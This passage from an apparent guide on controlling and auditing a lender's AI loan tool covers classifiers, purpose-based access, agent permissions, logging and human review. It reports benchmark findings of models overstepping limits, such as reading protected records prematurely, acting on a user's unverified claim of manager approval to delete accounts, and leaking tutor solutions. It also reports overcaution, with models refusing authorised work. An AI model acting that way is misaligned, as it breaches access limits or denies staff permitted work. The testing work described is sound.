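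A topic classifier is a separate, usually small model that labels each request and blocks those outside the permitted subject. COSO recommends topic blocks for chat assistants and suggests counting blocked prompts as a metric, but that number is hard to interpret. Suppose the lender's staff send 12,000 requests a quarter to an office chatbot approved only for drafting letters, and 60 are off-topic. A classifier that catches 95% of off-topic requests and wrongly blocks 2% of proper ones would block 57 of the 60, along with about 239 proper requests, so about four in five blocked requests would be legitimate work. A classifier also uses only the text of a request, and a question about whether someone can repay €20,000 may be worded the same way for a personal loan and a business loan.

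The easiest limit to set up is an instruction in the system prompt, the text a company gives a model ahead of each conversation. An instruction can express limits that an access list cannot, such as "do not speculate about an applicant's health". But it does not block anything itself, so it works only if the model follows it.

### Purpose-based access control

Purpose-based access control checks why someone wants data, in addition to the ordinary check on who they are. The company labels each kind of data with the purposes it may be used for and gives each user a list of purposes she may state. Every request must state a purpose, and the system grants the request only if that purpose is on both the data's label and the user's list.

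For example, the lender could label payslips with the purposes "personal loan decision" and "fraud check", and allow reviewers to state only "personal loan decision". A reviewer who requests a payslip for that purpose would get it. If she stated "fraud check", the request would fail because reviewers aren't allowed to state that purpose. A marketing employee who stated "marketing" would also be refused, because the payslip's label doesn't include it.

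The system can check only the stated purpose, which may not be the real one. A reviewer could enter "personal loan decision" to open a payslip, then pass the income figure to a colleague in marketing. A complete record of requests would therefore prove that each request stated a permitted purpose, but not that staff used the data for that purpose.

The lender can make it harder to misstate a purpose by having the system determine it from the work in progress instead of letting users choose it from a menu. The system could release a payslip only when the reviewer has an open application from that person assigned to her. This would stop her from browsing payslips outside her own cases, though she could still misuse the ones within them.

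When an AI tool uses labelled data, its output also has to carry the label. A recommendation to decline reveals something about the applicant's finances, so it should have the same restrictions as the payslip it was based on. If the tool saves its recommendation as unlabelled text, the marketing department could read it without requesting the payslip.

### How well models keep to a role

Restricting who can log in or blocking exports works the same way whatever the model writes, but limits in a system prompt work only if the model follows them. Researchers have tested whether models do so in several ways.

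*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and six closed ones. System prompts gave each model 21 jobs, such as banking helper or medical scheduler. Each prompt described the role, the permitted and forbidden behaviour, and a standard reply for questions outside the role. The models then received questions that belonged to the job and 3,351 factual questions that did not. The off-topic questions came in a plain version and a version reworded to resemble the assistant's subject.

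| Model | Answered on-topic questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused reworded off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

These English-language results are from 2025, and every company behind the closed models has since released stronger versions. The differences between models still matter to an auditor, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro look almost equally reliable until the test questions resemble real work.

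A prompt that works for one model may also fail with another. Lei and colleagues added a short reminder after each question, telling the model to return to its system prompt. Llama went from refusing 4% of reworded questions to refusing 85%, and still answered 98% of proper ones. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from refusing 3% of proper questions to refusing 43%. A company that changes its model therefore has to test its prompt again, even if the prompt is unchanged.

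Off-topic exam questions are an artificial test, because employees are more likely to push a tool slightly beyond its role while trying to finish their work. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) simulated such users. It tested three smaller models in five roles, including financial adviser, tutor and job interviewer, with 240 conversations for each combination of model and role. Another model had to play the users plausibly, and a judge model scored every reply against four principles for the role.

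Failures clustered in roles that required the model to withhold help the user wanted. As a tutor, Qwen3-32B clearly broke the rule against giving students the solution in 83.6% of conversations. The search looked for situations that cause failures, so this is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. The scores also depend on the judge, which agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), which examined chatbots bound by several company rules at once, also found that error estimates varied with the model family used as judge.

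The lender could see this pattern if a reviewer asks the loan tool what interest rate would suit an applicant. The request is polite and seems harmless, so a model trained to be helpful may well answer it.

### Checks inside and outside the model

A model follows a role more easily when it is told what the user is allowed to do. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this information helps. They wrote 135 pairs of office scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the model should carry it out in one and refuse it in the other, because either the user's permissions or the source of the instruction differs. They tested ten models in April and May 2026.

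Without information about permissions or sources, the models refused 40% of the unauthorised requests. They could not have done better because the authorised and unauthorised requests in each pair looked identical. When the models were given both the user's permissions and a label showing who had written each document, they refused 86%. A check outside the model that blocks every unauthorised action would, by definition, raise the rate to 100%. The researchers calculated that figure from the other results and did not build such a check.

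The averages don't show how much the models differed. Even with full information, Grok 4.20 refused only 32% of unauthorised requests. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98%, but completed only 33% to 61% of the authorised ones. Some models declined permitted work because the material seemed sensitive, giving explanations such as "this is HR data". An outside check cannot fix these refusals, because it can only block actions.

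Some limits are also hard to enforce from outside. Software can easily check whether a user may open a file, but it is much harder to determine whether an agent is sending the file because its user asked or because it is following instructions in a stranger's document. Siu and colleagues point out that no access list can settle this, since the check has to trace which text caused the action.

Instructions can't keep a model within its purpose when the deciding fact is in a company system that the model can't see. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that look reasonable to the model but break company policy because the model lacks facts such as who the recipient is or what a document is for. If only a lender's accounting system shows that an applicant will use a loan for a business, telling the model to refuse business loans won't help. Either the model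 needs that fact, or a system that has it must block the loan.

Models can also break a rule while gathering facts. *DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a company's bills. Before paying a new recipient, the agent must confirm that the company has verified the recipient, and it may open the bank details only after doing so. If it opens the verification record and the bank details at the same time and then refuses the payment, its final decision is right, but it has read a confidential record without permission.

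The test has 100 pairs of such tasks and was run on recent models, including GPT 6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. To pass a pair, a model had to complete the authorised request and avoid any violation in the unauthorised one. The best model, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of pairs. In 78.3% of the violations in unauthorised cases, the model read protected records prematurely. In only 9.3%, it made the wrong decision after gathering enough evidence. One version of Gemini 4 never took a forbidden action, but on the 42 tasks where opening a record could itself break a rule, it opened a protected record in 82% of the unauthorised cases.

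The researchers selected tasks partly because models found them difficult, so the failure rates don't represent those of an ordinary office. In a separate set of tasks fixed in advance, they told four models which checks to make, without revealing the results. Success rates on the 12 tasks with protected records rose from 31–86% to at least 97%, so clear instructions can help a great deal. But a company that monitored only final actions would have missed most of the violations in the larger test, which is a strong reason to use data permissions to limit what a tool can read.

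### AI agents

An AI agent plans its own steps and uses other software to carry them out, so it can do more damage than a tool that only writes text. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, warn that a filter on an agent's final output may run after the harm has occurred. By then the agent may have opened a file or changed a record, so limits have to apply to each step.

The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. Suppose the lender later approves an agent that prepares and sends decline letters, with its own register entry. The agent needs to read the reviewer's decision and the applicant's address, but it does not need the credit report or permission to change the decision. If it passes part of the work to another agent, the second agent should not receive more authority than the first. Sharma and Shah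 require this in their design, which they have not tested in experiments.

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a system that withholds tools outside an agent's role. In one scenario, a user claimed to a support agent that a manager had verbally approved deleting some accounts. When the agent had every tool available, it responded safely in 58% of 60 runs. When the system left the administrator role out of the session, the agent responded safely in every run. The system also blocked refunds above $500, and no forbidden action went through in any of the 13 scenarios.

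Employees of the company that sells the system ran the tests on a simulation of its access checks. The result is probably due more to removing the tools than to this particular product, because a group of specialised agents also scored 100% once the session excluded the administrator. An agent in this system can add roles during a conversation, so an auditor should examine every role available to it, not just the one it starts with.

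Each agent also needs its own account. If the letter agent works through a reviewer's login, it inherits all her permissions, and nobody can later tell her actions from the agent's. The system should also record the person for whom the agent is acting and allow only actions that both that person and the agent are permitted to take. Otherwise, anyone who can send the agent a request could use it to do things they aren't permitted to do themselves, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Siu and colleagues examined the code of four open-source agent systems from the OpenClaw family. None gave the model a stable user identifier or a list of the user's permissions, and the researchers found no check that compared an agent's action with those permissions.

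Some actions should also wait for a person. An instruction to "ask a reviewer before sending" is not enough, because the agent could skip it. The lender should configure its mailing system to hold every decline letter until a reviewer releases it from her own account. This works only under certain conditions:

- The agent cannot log in as a reviewer, release a letter or change the release rule.
- The release applies to one exact letter, so any later change requires a new release.
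- A letter that nobody releases stays in the queue, however long it waits.

With these settings, the lender can prove that a reviewer's account released each letter. Whether she read the file first is a separate question.

### Turning the lender's rules into settings

The lender can use settings to block its three forbidden uses and collect the same kinds of evidence for each: the exported configuration, the change history, and a test in which the system refuses a forbidden request. No standard prescribes this exact combination, which is based on what each item can show.

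| Forbidden use | Settings | Exported configuration | Change history | Test that should end in a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business loans | The tool accepts only applications that carry the personal loan code, which comes from the loan system and not from the user. The tool's account cannot open business loan files | The accepted codes and the account's data permissions | Every change to the codes or permissions | A tester submits an invented business loan application |
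| Interest rates | The tool cannot write to the pricing system, and the pricing system does not accept the tool's output | The tool's permitted actions and the pricing system's data sources | Every new action or connection | A tester tries to send a recommendation to the pricing system |
| Marketing | No marketing account can open the tool. Export is off, and only the loan file system receives recommendations | The account list, the export setting and the list of receiving systems | Every change to accounts, exports or receiving systems | A marketing test account tries to log in, and a reviewer's test account tries to export a recommendation |

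The exported configuration should come straight from the system, preferably while the auditor watches, because an administrator could edit a spreadsheet. The export shows only what the setting was at that moment, so the refusal test is needed to show whether it works. The test record should include the time, the account, the request, the response and the version of the tool.

Every refusal test needs a matching request that the system should accept. If the tester submits a business loan application while the tool is out of service, the application will fail for the wrong reason. The tester can rule that out if the tool accepts a personal loan application from the same account a minute later. The test also has to run on the live system or on a copy whose settings the auditor has compared with the live ones.

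One refusal is good evidence that a fixed rule such as the product code works, because the same input should give the same result each time, but it is weak evidence for a limit in a system prompt or a classifier. If a tester asks the loan tool in 40 different ways to suggest an interest rate and it refuses every time, the true failure rate for such requests could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 refusals in a row to bring that upper limit down to 1%, and even then the result holds only for requests similar to those in the test. The lender therefore has good reason to block interest rates through the pricing system and use the prompt as a backup.

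Even with these settings, an employee could enter a business loan under the personal loan code, consult a recommendation when choosing a rate, or copy names by hand for the marketing department. The lender can therefore use this evidence to claim that the settings block particular ways of misusing the tool, but not that no forbidden use took place.

### Why one screenshot does not cover a quarter

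If the lender gives its auditor a screenshot from 30 September showing that export is off, the screenshot is evidence for that day only. An administrator might have switched export on for two days in August, or left it on all summer and switched it off the day before the audit.

A screenshot from a random day in the 92-day quarter from July to September has about a 2% chance of catching a particular two-day lapse. Weekly screenshots would raise that chance to only about 29%.

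To cover the whole quarter, the lender needs the configuration from 1 July, every change since then and the configuration from 30 September. The auditor starts with the first configuration, applies the changes in order and checks that the result matches the last. If it doesn't, the history is incomplete. A match suggests that the history is complete but doesn't prove it, because two missing changes could cancel out, as when someone switches export on and then off again. The history should therefore come from a log that administrators cannot edit.

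It also has to include changes made outside the tool. If the tool admits everyone in a group called "loan reviewers", adding a marketing employee to that group gives her access without changing any of the tool's settings. The provider may also update the model on its own servers, so the lender needs a dated list of versions from the provider.

If a setting follows a fixed rule and a complete history shows that it did not change during the quarter, one successful refusal test can support a conclusion about the whole quarter. The PCAOB's standard on internal control lets auditors apply similar reasoning to fully automated controls from one year to the next, as long as the company's controls over changes and access also work. This reasoning doesn't apply to limits that depend on a model's behaviour, so the lender should test those limits repeatedly throughout the quarter and whenever the provider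 updates the model.

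## Usage logs and the handling of unapproved use

The lender's settings cannot stop an employee from entering a business loan under the personal loan code. To find out whether anyone has done so, the lender needs a usage log, an automatic record of each use of the tool.

### What a log entry should contain

| Field | The lender's entry | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| User | The account of the person who made the request, even if another system passed it on | Every entry names the loan system and none names a person |
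| Time | 14 August 2026, 10:42 | Nobody can tell whether the approval was in force |
| Tool and model version | Loan tool 4.2, with the provider's model number | An unapproved update goes unnoticed |
| Input reference | Application number | An auditor cannot find the file |
| Output | Recommendation to decline | Nobody can trace where the recommendation went |
| Declared purpose | Personal loan decision, taken from the product code | The lender cannot compare the use with its register |
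| Rule applied | Product code check, under the register entry of 15 June | A permitted request looks the same as an unchecked one |
| Result | Accepted and written to the loan file | Blocked attempts leave no trace |

No standard prescribes this exact list. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar minimum: the system, time, input reference, output, operator and any risk flags. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes adding approvals and waivers to the same record. In its example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to establish which version was running that day, with which prompt, and who had approved it. In many companies, those facts are scattered across configuration files and emails.

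The declared purpose is the hardest field to get right. UK law used to require police forces and other law enforcement bodies to log a justification whenever someone looked up or disclosed personal data. The Home Office (2023) reported difficulties with the logging rules, especially with recording justifications, and noted that 12 EU countries had postponed similar requirements for their older systems. In 2025, *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act removed the requirement to log a justification. *What is logging?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), describes a log as the "who, what and when" of an action. The lender can still fill in the purpose easily because its loan system already holds a product code, but the entry will be wrong whenever the code is wrong.

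### Log duties in the EU AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act deal with logs, and they apply to credit tools from 2 December 2027. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article specifies minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. The provider of a credit tool therefore has to work out which fields to log from the purposes the article lists.

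Technical standards should eventually fill in the details. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes a section on events that help deployers monitor a system. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the standard's publication date.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, although financial institutions must keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law. If the lender's tool runs on the provider's servers, the lender may not control the logs, so its contract should entitle it to copies.

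Six months is too short for many audits. If the lender deleted entries after six months, an auditor who arrived on 1 February 2027 to examine July to September would find July missing. The Act also requires the retention period to suit the system's intended purpose, which is a reason to keep credit logs longer.

A lender that keeps a log must still meet its duties on instructions and oversight under Article 26, and must still tell applicants that it uses the tool on them. If the lender has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight, when they need a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and an escalation route.

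### When a log cannot answer the question

A company can meet its logging duty and still have a log that cannot settle a dispute. Janssen (2026) explains in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that if two different sets of facts would produce the same log, nobody can tell from the log alone which of them occurred. If the lender's log recorded only that an officer made a request at 10:42 and that the system permitted it, the entry would be the same for a personal loan and a business loan.

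Janssen concludes that a record can support a yes-or-no finding about particular events only if it labels the events in the terms the law or rule uses, such as "protected data", and includes the relationship on which the finding depends, such as whether a message drew on a particular document. Janssen applies this requirement to four questions: whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether a person could have intervened, whether an information barrier held, and whether delegated authority was valid at the moment of use.

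In the paper's main example, one AI agent reads confidential documents about a deal and another sends a message to a trading desk. Both agents had permission for what they did, so a plain log shows nothing wrong. The log does not record whether information from the documents reached the message, which would mean the barrier had failed. Similarly, if the lender's log showed a reviewer opening recommendations and marketing had a new mailing list a day later, the log would not show whether the list used information from the recommendations.

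The core of this argument, that a record cannot reveal what it does not contain, is true almost by definition. Its practical importance depends on how often real logs lack these labels and relationships, which Janssen has not measured. The paper describes a planned experiment in which three panels of experts judge the same cases, one using a plain log, one a log with provenance, and one a fully labelled record, but it reports no results. Janssen accepts that the argument would be false or trivial if the panel with the plain log did as well as the panel with the full record.

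The argument also applies less to legal findings than its title suggests, because regulators and courts can combine a log with other evidence and often need only decide what is more likely than not. In Victoria, Australia, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a court report. No available log showed what the worker had typed, and the worker denied entering personal information. The state's privacy regulator, OVIC, still found on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names (*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, 2024). The suspect passages contained many names, and colleagues said the worker had typed in clients' names when demonstrating the tool. OVIC also doubted that someone trying to save time would have removed the names and then put them back.

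Labels can be false too, as Janssen acknowledges. The test is still useful before anything goes wrong, because the lender can list the yes-or-no questions a regulator might ask and check whether its log entries would differ depending on the true answer.

### What tamper evidence proves

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that ordinary application logs record events well enough, but that it is hard to prove to a regulator six months later that nobody modified them.

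One way to detect changes to a log is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of text, and in practice any change to the text changes the code. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If an administrator alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

An administrator with full control of the log could get around this by recalculating every later hash. They could also delete the last 100 entries, which would leave a shorter but valid chain. The lender can make both changes detectable by sending the latest hash to its outside auditor every day. The auditor can later check that the log still contains each of those hashes.

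Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a stricter prototype. The prototype numbers every entry, rejects a log with a gap in the numbers, and issues a signed receipt for each decision. It can also wait until an entry is on disk before releasing the decision, so that a crash cannot erase the evidence. On the test computer, waiting cut the speed from about 27,000 entries a second to about 240. This would hardly affect the lender, because the system could still write a whole quarter's entries in under a minute.

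Even with these protections, the log proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the system wrote them. Beshane's prototype does not verify the user, model or time that another program reports to it, and it has no record of requests that bypass it. If a business loan were logged as a personal loan, the incorrect entry would remain in the log unchanged.

### Finding use that the settings did not block

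The lender can start by having software compare every log entry with the register. This comparison finds accounts not on the list, versions other than 4.2, and use after the approval expired. It cannot find a business loan logged under a personal loan code, because that entry matches the register.

To find those, the lender has to compare the log with a system that records what happened next. Every recommendation should lead to a decision letter about a personal loan, and any that doesn't needs an explanation. A decision letter without a log entry means that the log is incomplete or that someone decided the case without the tool. Driouich and colleagues list other common gaps in logs, including omitting whole types of event, recording only a sample of events, and not identifying the system version.

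Reading a random sample of requests can uncover kinds of misuse that nobody thought to search for, but it is likely to miss rare ones. Suppose 14 of the quarter's 12,031 recommendations were for disguised business loans. An auditor who read 60 at random would have about a 7% chance of seeing at least one.

A company's usage logs do not cover tools it never approved, because those tools do not write to them. Network records can show which employees visited an AI website from a company device, and expense claims can reveal paid subscriptions. Neither will show a free account used on an employee's own phone, away from the company's network.

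The Victorian department checked network records after the ChatGPT incident. Nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees had opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023, but the records did not show what anyone had typed or received. The department emailed those employees to ask how they used such tools, and ten replied. OVIC concluded that the department did not know the nature, extent or appropriateness of ChatGPT use among its staff.

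### Detailed logs and privacy

A log of full requests would have resolved the question about the child protection worker, but it would also have created another copy of very sensitive information about a family. The lender can avoid most of this duplication for its loan tool by logging only the application number, because the application is already in the loan file. Logging an office chatbot's use is harder because the text of a request may exist nowhere else, and without it an auditor cannot tell whether the chatbot was used for a letter or a credit assessment.

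Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with links to fuller records that fewer people can open. A hash can confirm that a document produced later is the original, but it cannot recover a deleted document. It also does not reliably hide simple data such as a monthly income, because anyone could hash every plausible amount and see which result matches.

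Data protection law also affects how long the lender may keep a log. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, but the Act lets other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, override it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the basic fields for several years and delete the text of chatbot requests much sooner, unless it is needed for an investigation.

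Staff have an interest in this too, because a usage log records their working day. The ICO's *Who must keep logs?*, which is for law enforcement bodies, advises telling users about the logging and notes that this may deter misuse. The ICO's *What are the security considerations for logging?* stresses that logs must be secure, especially if an organisation may need them as evidence in a disciplinary case. The lender should also state what it will use the logs for. If a manager later used a log meant for detecting misuse to rank reviewers by speed, the lender would be using staff data for a new purpose, which it forbids marketing to do with customer data.

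### Fourteen business loans

On 1 October 2026, the lender compares its log for the third quarter with its decision letters. The log has 12,031 recommendations, but there are only 12,000 letters. Of the 31 recommendations left over, 12 belong to applicants who withdrew and five are the lender's own test applications. One business loan officer opened the files for the other 14. He had no account on the tool, but he could create a personal loan file in the loan system, read the recommendation there and cancel the file a few minutes later.

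The lender first finds out whether the misuse is still going on and whom it affected. The head of personal lending, who owns the tool, removes the officer's access to personal loan files but keeps the tool running, because the misuse happened through only one route. She also stops the routine deletion of logs and has a colleague search for the same pattern in other officers' files. The same day, the lender opens a record of the kind Ojewale and colleagues recommend, covering when someone detected the problem, who triaged it, what evidence they consulted, what they decided and what follow-up they still have to do.

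The officer had followed the tool's recommendations in all 14 decisions, approving nine loans and declining five. An analyst who has not seen the recommendations then reassesses the applications under the business lending policy. She would have approved two of the declined loans and declined one of the approved ones. The lender offers the two businesses a new decision and tells them why. It cannot simply cancel the loan it should not have made, so it monitors repayment. Some of the borrowers are sole traders, so the legal department also checks whether data protection law requires the lender to notify anyone.

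The Victorian department's review was much larger and less conclusive. The department withdrew the court report, submitted a replacement and notified the people affected and the regulator. Senior staff then examined all 796 cases the worker's unit had handled in a year. They found signs of ChatGPT, such as American spelling and overly positive descriptions, in 100 cases, but sometimes disagreed about whether the cause was the software or poor practice. OVIC asked for a sample and received nine documents. It agreed that none was as harmful as the original report, which had treated a doll that the father had used for sexual purposes as evidence of good parenting. The lender's loan system had logged its 14 cases, so the lender could identify them exactly.

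Discipline depends on what the officer knew. He correctly points out that the acceptable use policy allows "approved tools for lending decisions". OVIC rejected a similar reliance on general rules, finding that the department's staff could not have learned from them whether or how to use ChatGPT. The lender therefore does not punish the officer for using the tool but gives him a written warning for entering false product codes. It also asks who else knew, since the Victorian worker's colleagues had known about the ChatGPT use for three or four months.

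Finally, the lender changes its settings. The loan system now rejects the personal loan code if the customer number belongs to a business, and it hides recommendations from everyone outside personal lending. The policy now names the permitted product, and the comparison with decision letters now runs weekly. A tester then repeats the officer's steps to confirm that they fail. OVIC also required technical measures because it considered policy and guidance insufficient for child protection work. It ordered the department to block 15 named tools for child protection staff until November 2026, scan regularly for new ones and report every six months on whether the measures worked.

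### Why a claim of no breaches is weak evidence

If the lender told its auditor that nobody had misused the tool, the auditor could not tell whether staff had followed the rules or the lender had not checked. The Victorian department, for example, could not see what staff typed, and its own reviewers had found signs of ChatGPT in 100 cases. Its secretary still replied to OVIC that the court report was "an isolated incident" and that the use of generative AI was "not prolific".

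An auditor can pick one of the 14 recorded business loans, trace it from the log to the cancelled file and the analyst's reassessment, and try the officer's method herself. The lender also knew that the log contained five test applications, and the comparison picked out all five, which is evidence that it detects recommendations without a decision letter. No auditing standard ranks a file of handled breaches above a clean report, so ranking it higher here is an inference from what each allows an auditor to check.

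The file covers only the routes the lender searched, so it would not reveal a reviewer who copied names by hand for marketing. If another officer used the same trick in November, that would also count against the lender, because the correction would have failed. If the weekly comparisons find no more business loans by the end of December, the lender can report a clean quarter, and the auditor will have a reason to believe it, because the same check found 14 the quarter before.

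## Records of individual human reviews

The lender can use its system to prove that a decline letter went out only after a reviewer's account released it. To show that the reviewer examined the application first, the lender needs a record of the review itself. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem, because companies rely on managers to review their accounts, and a manager may leave only a signature as evidence of the review.

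### What auditors look for besides a signature

PCAOB inspectors examined 309 audits in 2010. In 46 of them, the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's internal control. In these and later inspections, weak testing of management reviews was among the most frequent failings.

The PCAOB's staff responded with a practice alert, *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013), which contains the warning about sign-offs. The alert is guidance on existing standards and creates no new rules.

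Its worked example is a company with four branches. Each month, a branch's financial controller compares costs such as wages and utilities with last year's figures and the forecast. The controller investigates any difference above a set threshold and discusses the results with the chief financial officer. To test this review, the auditor obtains the figures the controller used, repeats the comparison and sees whether the same differences stand out. The auditor then checks how the controller followed up on them, and may sit in on the discussions or read summaries of them.

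Most of what the staff ask auditors to examine has a counterpart in the review of a recommended decline. The alert is about accounts, so the right-hand column below is an inference.

| What the auditor examines | Review of branch costs | Review of a recommended decline |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Catching a serious error in the accounts | Catching a decline that the credit policy does not support |
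| Precision | Each branch or only the company total; a low or a high threshold | Each figure or only a general impression |
| Steps taken | Comparing the figures and investigating differences | Reading the documents and recalculating what the applicant can afford |
| Competence and authority | The controller understands the accounts and can have them corrected | The reviewer understands the credit policy and can approve the loan herself |
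| Frequency | Monthly, early enough to prevent a serious error | Every recommended decline, before the letter goes out |
| Information used | Accounts and forecasts | Application documents and the tool's output |
| How differences were resolved | An explanation or a corrected entry | Reasons for following or rejecting the recommendation |

The auditor should also test the information that reviewers use. If a review depends on a report from a computer system, PCAOB standards require the auditor to test the controls over that report's accuracy and completeness. Suppose the lender's review screen shows only two of an applicant's three payslips. Even a careful reviewer would calculate the wrong income every time, although her notes would look thorough. The auditor can find the error by comparing the screen with the original loan file.

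PCAOB standards also forbid an auditor to conclude that a control works just because the accounts contained no errors. Similarly, a quarter without complaints from declined applicants is little evidence that the six reviewers' checks work.

The comparison with accounting is weak in several ways. A branch controller starts from last year's costs, which don't depend on this year's accounts, but the loan reviewer starts from the tool's answer and has nothing to compare it with unless she works out her own.

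Financial auditors can also disregard errors too small to mislead investors. A lender cannot disregard a wrong decline in this way, however small the loan is relative to its total business, because the applicant bears the full harm and a generous decision for somebody else does not make up for it.

Accounting errors are often discovered later, for example when a supplier's invoice doesn't match the books. But a lender that turns down an applicant who would have repaid will probably never find out. An auditor can test whether the rejection followed the credit policy, but usually not whether the applicant was a good risk.

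The lender's reviewers also carry out far more reviews, 3,000 a quarter compared with 12 for the four controllers combined. A two-page memo is reasonable for a branch's accounts but not for a loan application, so the lender needs a short record with carefully chosen contents.

### What regulators count as a real review

The most detailed test for individual decisions is in a UK draft of 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ADM stands for automated decision-making, which the ICO uses for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. For the involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

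- assess the decision at a point where doing so has an actual impact on the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The ICO says these criteria are not exhaustive and wants reviewers to apply them every time they make a decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If a manager at the lender read 90 of the 9,000 approvals, the other 8,910 would still be solely automated.

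The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. If a reviewer opens the file after the lender has sent a decline letter, she is too late, however carefully she reads it. Building the system or typing in the applicant's details doesn't count as involvement in a decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO considers those decisions to lack meaningful involvement.

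The draft says that organisations "should" keep a record of how the person was involved, but it doesn't list what the record should contain. Because the draft uses "should" here and "must" for the timing rule, a missing record probably wouldn't turn a human decision into an automated one, but the lender would struggle to prove that a person had made it.

The consultation on the draft has closed, according to ICO (2026), but no final version seems to have appeared by 5 December, and its wording may well differ from the draft. The regulator also has to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In *Automated decision making* (2026), Burges Salmon expected the code later in the year, but Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) still carried an article on what to expect from it. Organisations clearly need some guidance, as ICO's *ADM impact assessment*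 (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its own guidance on 23 July 2025, which its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents as practical help. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) makes the guidance sound more binding, saying that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including some that the algorithm did not use, and need manageable workloads and genuine authority to override. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that respondents to the consultation had asked for clarity about the guidance's legal status.

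A reviewer may need more information than the algorithm had. In an example from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as underperforming for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. The ICO has a similar example in which an HR manager reviews the data from an automated clocking-in system and then issues a warning for lateness. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement without mentioning whether the manager looked at anything besides the clocking data, which would not have shown a reason such as a dentist's appointment.

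The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in May 2026. It is a self-assessment for those institutions, not a test of legal compliance, and is more concrete about records than the UK draft. Under the checklist, institutions should have "clear evidence" that staff can trace every decision to its grounds and justification. They should also record and analyse all overrides, set a maximum workload per shift and measure how quickly operators react. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, more than one person should review the case independently, with a documented way to break a tie.

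Giving every decline a second review would raise the reviewers' workload from 3,000 to 6,000 reviews a quarter. The lender could limit second reviews to cases where the first reviewer disagrees with the tool or is unsure, but it should also include some ordinary declines. Otherwise, nobody would check the decisions of a reviewer who always agreed with the tool and was never unsure. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first one's conclusion.

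A reviewer's presence may not be enough. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and provide effective oversight. The publication disclaims any legal interpretation, so this is design advice. For the lender, it means a decline should count as automated if the only record of the review is a click, until other evidence shows otherwise.

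California's definition, the three-part test that Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, is the shortest. Unlike the three European documents, it is part of binding regulations. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* contrasts California's exemption for human-reviewed decisions with the Colorado Privacy Act, which also covers some processing that people review. That act is separate from the AI statute that Colorado passed in 2026.

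| | UK draft | Dutch guidance | EDPS checklist | California definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | All relevant factors, beyond the algorithm's inputs | Plain-language reasoning and a confidence score | The output and other relevant information |
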